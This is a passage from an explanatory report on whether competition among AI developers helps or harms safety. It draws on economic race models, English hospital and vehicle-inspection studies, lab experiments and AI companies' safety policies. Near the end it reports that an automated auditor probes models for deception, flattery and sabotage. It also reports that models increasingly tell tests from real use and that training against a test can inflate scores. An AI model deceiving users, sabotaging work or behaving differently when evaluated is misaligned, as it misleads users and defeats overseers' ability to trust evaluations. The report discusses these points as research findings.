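The earlier example also assumed a liability of 3, and at k = 0.9 the two rivals still raced. Raising the liability to 4 would lower Es to −0.5 and make both wait. So liability that is right for a monopolist can be too weak for two competitors. Choi and colleagues prefer to address the causes of the race, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which reduce first-mover advantage, or by giving academics computing power so that AI systems become less alike. They accept that governments may have few ways to do this and may need to regulate releases directly. A liability rule also can't make a company pay more than everything it owns, even when the harm is greater.

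### Dividing resources between speed and safety

The firms in that model choose when to launch, but can't spend more to make their products safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes safety spending in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

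Fragmentation, meaning more and smaller firms, raises that risk even if the industry's total resources stay the same. If 100 researchers all work for one company, it is certain to finish first, so moving one of them from safety to speed only brings the finish date forward. If they are split evenly among five companies, moving one to speed also raises that company's chance of beating its four rivals. Every company has this extra incentive, so fewer of the 100 end up working on safety.

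Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so risky that it has negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, yet the firms still race. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to a race in which the winner gets nearly everything. If the loser suffers the same catastrophe, how bad it would be stops affecting the decision to race. Liability that falls only on the responsible firm can restore a reason to wait, but nobody could collect it after an extinction, so the firm would have to bear the cost beforehand, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

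In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival. It makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. This is probably because moving faster both improves a firm's odds of winning and brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, AGI is beneficial on average, so its earlier arrival gives firms an extra reason to hurry. Above it, AGI is harmful on average, so they have a reason to hold back. Firms with more resources will reach AGI soon anyway, so the date matters less to them. With few firms, this weakens a reason to hurry and leaves more resources for safety, but with many, it weakens a reason for restraint.

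Limiting computing power could reduce safety work in a market with few developers, which complicates proposals to do so. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Merger law generally aims to do the opposite, and a government would need to be quite sure of the model before following that advice.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result from a different experiment, in which adding a firm leaves the others' computing power unchanged, so the industry as a whole grows. In Gan's scenario, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into making AI more capable when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum the model allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the direction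 of the change is more informative than the exact figures. Gan also assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger if the share of computing power put into capability stays the same. If each additional lab brings its own danger instead, labs may slow down as more join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The models differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. In the Harris School's account, if a firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each firm would have anyway. Otherwise, a small slowdown by one firm makes the others speed up.

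Rivals also have to be able to see each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that, once the risk is high enough, would each stop if and only if the other did. The race always ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the delay is long enough. Outside auditors could therefore help even without the power to stop a project, if they reported quickly and rivals believed them.

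### When competing firms pay for their own accidents

Rivalry looks much better for safety in the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). One provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer.

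The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which lets it expand and take sales from the others. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one agency's accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to all five together. More than half of its gain comes out of its rivals' profits. The agencies would save money by agreeing to spend less on safety, much as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

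Adding competitors does not necessarily make the chatbots safer. Going from two such agencies to five cuts each one's gain from lower accident costs by about a third, because each sells less and earns less per sale. An agency with four rivals may therefore invest less in safety than it would with one, but still more than a cartel of five would choose. People who cite Tsoy's result in favour of competition should distinguish the comparison with a smaller market from the comparison with a cartel.

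The provider has a different problem because its training helps every agency, but it earns a return only through the fees it negotiates with each one separately. If $1 million of safety training would save the agencies $1.5 million and the provider could recover half of the savings, it would spend $1 million to get $750,000 back. It therefore wouldn't do the training, although everyone could gain if the agencies jointly paid for it. Underinvestment relative to a coordinated industry isn't certain, since coordination would also eliminate safety spending that only serves to win customers from rivals. With enough agencies to sell to, the provider may even do all the safety training itself.

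Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards can raise investment, but that very strict ones might drive the provider out of the market or discourage businesses from using the model. The analysis excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that more training data can reduce. Its main version has only one provider, so it can't show whether rivalry between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would make their models safer.

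### Why a monopolist needs standards too

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, accept part of the argument that a single developer might be safer than several racing each other. A developer without close rivals has less reason to skimp on safety research, and regulators can watch a few companies more easily than many. But its customers have nowhere else to go, which weakens market discipline, the pressure that customers put on a firm by leaving when its product gets worse.

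They expected the market for the most advanced models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several, because training costs a great deal and serving one more user costs little. They therefore argued that regulators should treat the makers of those models somewhat like electricity companies, set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, and stop the makers from shutting out new rivals.

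Vipra and Korinek argue that concentration has its own safety problems. Monopoly profits can pay for faster development of dangerous abilities and for lobbying against safety rules. If the whole economy relies on one model, a single flaw can cause failures everywhere at once. The market has not become a monopoly since they wrote, but the French authority estimates that three companies hold most of it.

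The argument about market discipline applies best to harm that users notice. For harm to third parties, firms need safety standards whether they are monopolists or have many rivals.

### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Changing one assumption can reverse a model's result. In Tsoy's model, if chatbot accidents hurt only outsiders and nobody made the travel agencies pay for the harm, the agencies would have no accident costs to cut and no reason to buy safety. In the worked example with perfect testing, if being first were worth nothing (k = ½), Ep would be zero and both firms would wait.

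| Model | Who bears the harm | Can buyers see safety? | What being first is worth | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Society, except for the firm's liability L | No, only a launch reveals it to the market | An extra market share of k − ½ | Launches too early if k is high, sometimes too late if k is low |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone, including firms that lose the race | Buyers play no part | Enormous | More firms mean less safety |
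| Tsoy | The businesses that use the model, through their costs | Yes, those businesses know what the provider has invested | Nothing, there is no race | Businesses invest more than a cartel would, but the provider may invest too little |

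## Evidence from other industries, experiments and AI companies

Like the economic models, real industries differ in who bears the harm and in whether buyers can see how safe a product is. Researchers have measured how competition affects safety in several industries, and the most useful evidence comes from hospitals and vehicle inspections.

### Hospitals in England

In 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) told family doctors in England to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. A new booking website showed each hospital's distance and waiting time. The NHS was also introducing a fixed payment for each diagnosis, so a hospital could not attract patients by charging less, though it could keep any surplus.

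Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals with many nearby rivals and hospitals with few, because the reform exposed only the first group to much competition. The share of heart-attack patients alive after 30 days was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Deaths from all causes were also lower at hospitals with more rivals, by a similar margin, and those hospitals did not spend detectably more.

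Heart attack patients cannot compare hospitals, so the most likely explanation is that hospitals competing for planned operations became better run in general. A 2015 study found better management at English hospitals that faced more competition. However, a commentator for the Health Foundation, a British charity, thinks the research on death rates overstates the benefit of competition because it relies on routine hospital records. Adjusted death rates from those records may still partly reflect how ill the patients were when they arrived.

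An earlier attempt at competition seems to have gone worse. From 1991, health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for their patients under annual contracts, and hospitals had some freedom to compete on price. In *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) averaged each hospital's heart-attack death rate over 1995 to 1998 and compared it with how much competition it faced within travelling distance. Death rates were higher where there was more competition, but the effect was small. In the working-paper version (2000), they estimated that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised the death rate by 0.01, about a fifth of the standard error of those rates.

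Their explanation is that the buyers had tight budgets and could see prices, but the government did not publish hospital death rates until 1999. A hospital that spent money on better care would have looked expensive and no better than its neighbours. However, hospitals with many rivals tend to be in inner cities, where patients are poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues adjusted for this, but comparing places gives weaker evidence than comparing results before and after a reform.

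The two results fit the theory that competition raises quality more reliably when a regulator fixes the price. They don't prove it, because the 2006 reform also gave patients more information and let them choose for themselves. For harm to users, the AI market looks more like the 1990s NHS in that developers set their own prices and customers can compare prices much more easily than safety.

### Inspectors who compete for drivers

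New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, carried out by licensed private garages. The state sets the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the system in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). They used records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers want their cars to pass even if the emissions are too high. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer can bring a garage thousands of dollars in repairs.

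Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, about 7,000 out of every 100,000 would normally fail. One more competitor would let roughly 70 of those through, or one in every 100 that should have failed.

To check whether garages in dense neighbourhoods passed more cars because the cars were cleaner or because mechanics learned tricks from each other, Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electric utilities. These garages have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had a bigger effect on older cars, for which the rules made it easier to pass by erasing the stored fault codes before the test. The most lenient garages under competition were often new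 ones, which had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory discount.

The effect in Chile was much larger. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) draws on over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. About half of the roughly 50 local markets had only one inspection company, and the government added a competitor in 13 markets. When a competitor entered, the existing company's pass rate for emissions rose from 90% to about 95%, so it failed about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

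The first rival did most of the damage, and later ones added little. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection companies, they found almost no effect there either. If competition among AI developers also does most of its harm when the second firm arrives, a study of whether a tenth developer makes the other nine less careful could find no effect even if competition had already made them less careful.

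Chilean inspectors also check brakes and other safety features, and pass rates for those checks rose by about five points too. But Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and either repair them or drive more carefully, whereas they don't have the same reason to repair a dirty exhaust. That fits the distinction between harm to users and harm to third parties, although accidents have so many causes that a small increase would be hard to detect.

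Carmakers may respond to rivalry in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. But the German carmakers that the European Commission fined in 2021 had held back cleaner technology by agreeing not to compete, so both rivalry and collusion can expose people to more pollution.

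In both inspection studies, competition gave customers what they wanted, as it did for hospital patients. AI developers don't face the same direct demand for laxity as garages, because most of their customers don't want to attack a hospital's computers. But customers do get annoyed when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and a developer that loosens its safeguards to please them may also let through more of the dangerous requests.

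The closest parallel is the outside auditors that six American AI companies have agreed to hire. An auditor that fails a client's model risks losing the client to a more lenient firm. For vehicle inspections, Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single company, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to stations. A government could similarly assign auditors to AI developers.

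### Races and markets in the laboratory

Garages don't race to finish first, but the players did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it.

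A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all the points earned in the game. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had played six of nine rounds unsafely had a 60% chance of the setback. The loser did not face this risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. People did not behave detectably more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that players tended to copy each other. When the two players were level and one had just chosen safely, an unsafe move by the rival raised that player's odds of choosing unsafely next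 by about 80%.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely than those who were behind, but one version of the analysis gave a p-value of 0.048 and another gave 0.113, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Every player also had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer with no rival or less safe with four. The setback hit only the player who caused it, so nobody had to decide whether to put someone else at risk.

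In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game with two to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the game could change their choices. These results provide little evidence about how companies run by people would behave.

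*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) varied competition directly and on a much larger scale. It asked 45 research teams to each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity. Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.085 standard deviations. But the true effect varied between designs by about twice that much, and in two of the 45 experiments competition appeared to improve behaviour. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest showed no clear effect when analysed without the rest. These differences between designs are a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single game, including the AI race.

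Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which the cheaper way of making a product hurt someone outside the sale. Many buyers and sellers kept choosing the harmless version, though it cost more. An entry of the same name in FORRT's database of replications records one successful repeat. So customers sometimes care about strangers, and competition can then reward a careful firm. But customers have to know which product is harmful. The experiment made this obvious, but it rarely is with an AI model.

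If rivalry reduces good behaviour, letting rivals cooperate might restore it. Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2019), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested this in an experiment where two sellers could offer either a product that harmed a third party or a harmless one. In some groups, the sellers could first agree on which to offer, though they still competed on price. This made no significant difference to the share of harmless goods sold. How much the sellers and buyers cared about the third party mattered more. Gomez Martinez and colleagues therefore oppose a general cartel exemption for such agreements and would judge them case by case. The result is some evidence against a broad safe harbour for AI developers, but the sellers in the experiment were not in a race that an agreement could have helped them escape.

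### What AI companies have written about their rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

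A reasonable argument for this clause, unrelated to market share, is that OpenAI's own refusals protect fewer people if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model. But every developer could reason the same way, and each could point to whichever rival relaxed its safeguards last. The players in the race experiment did something similar when they copied a rival's unsafe move. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its standards, but by itself it is not evidence that the company has done so.

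Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 and narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. The company now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry weakens a safety commitment, because the promise depends on how close competitors are. The commitment concerns third parties as well as users. Models of AI races similarly predict that a firm with little to lose by waiting will wait.

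A company that wants to release a model anyway has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government at the time, so commercial rivalry was not the only pressure on it. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies were responsible for the race because they had stalled binding regulation for years. If Tegmark is right, the companies helped create the competitive pressure they face.

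The wider record is less bleak. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks were voluntary. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Competition did not stop them from adding these safeguards, which mainly protect third parties. They might have added them because they feared lawsuits or regulation, or because of their leaders' convictions. They still released the models, and this evidence does not show how long they would have kept testing without rivals.

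### Whether the market rewards safety

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has pushed AI developers towards safety. He says the pressure to release new models gives companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), because a model that deceives its users or sabotages their work is a bad product.

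His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds realistic conversations with another to try to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse, and a third model scores the result. Misalignment scores for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models fell during 2025 while the models became more capable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the test gave the company a measure it could steadily improve on.

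That is encouraging, but the scores might have fallen without rivalry, since alignment researchers were getting better tools anyway. A developer that trains against a test may also improve its score more than its model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good score harder to trust. Rinehart notes that xAI was an exception. It competes in the same market as the other three, so competition was evidently not enough to produce the improvement. The score also combines behaviour that harms users, such as flattery, with help for people who want to harm others, and customers have a reason to punish developers only for the first.

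Rinehart admits that the trend may not continue as models become more capable. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and learning from them. Learning from mistakes works well for flattery, because a developer can fix the model after users complain, but it works badly for a catastrophe that harms people who were never customers or leaves nobody to learn from it.

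Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rare example of customers apparently rewarding a company for protecting third parties. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. In the following days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, Axios reported. The new users may have agreed with the refusal, disliked the government, or simply heard of the app for the first time. Downloading an app takes little effort, and a few days of downloads don't measure lasting revenue. The refusal also may not have protected many people from military AI, because OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the department's decision. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.
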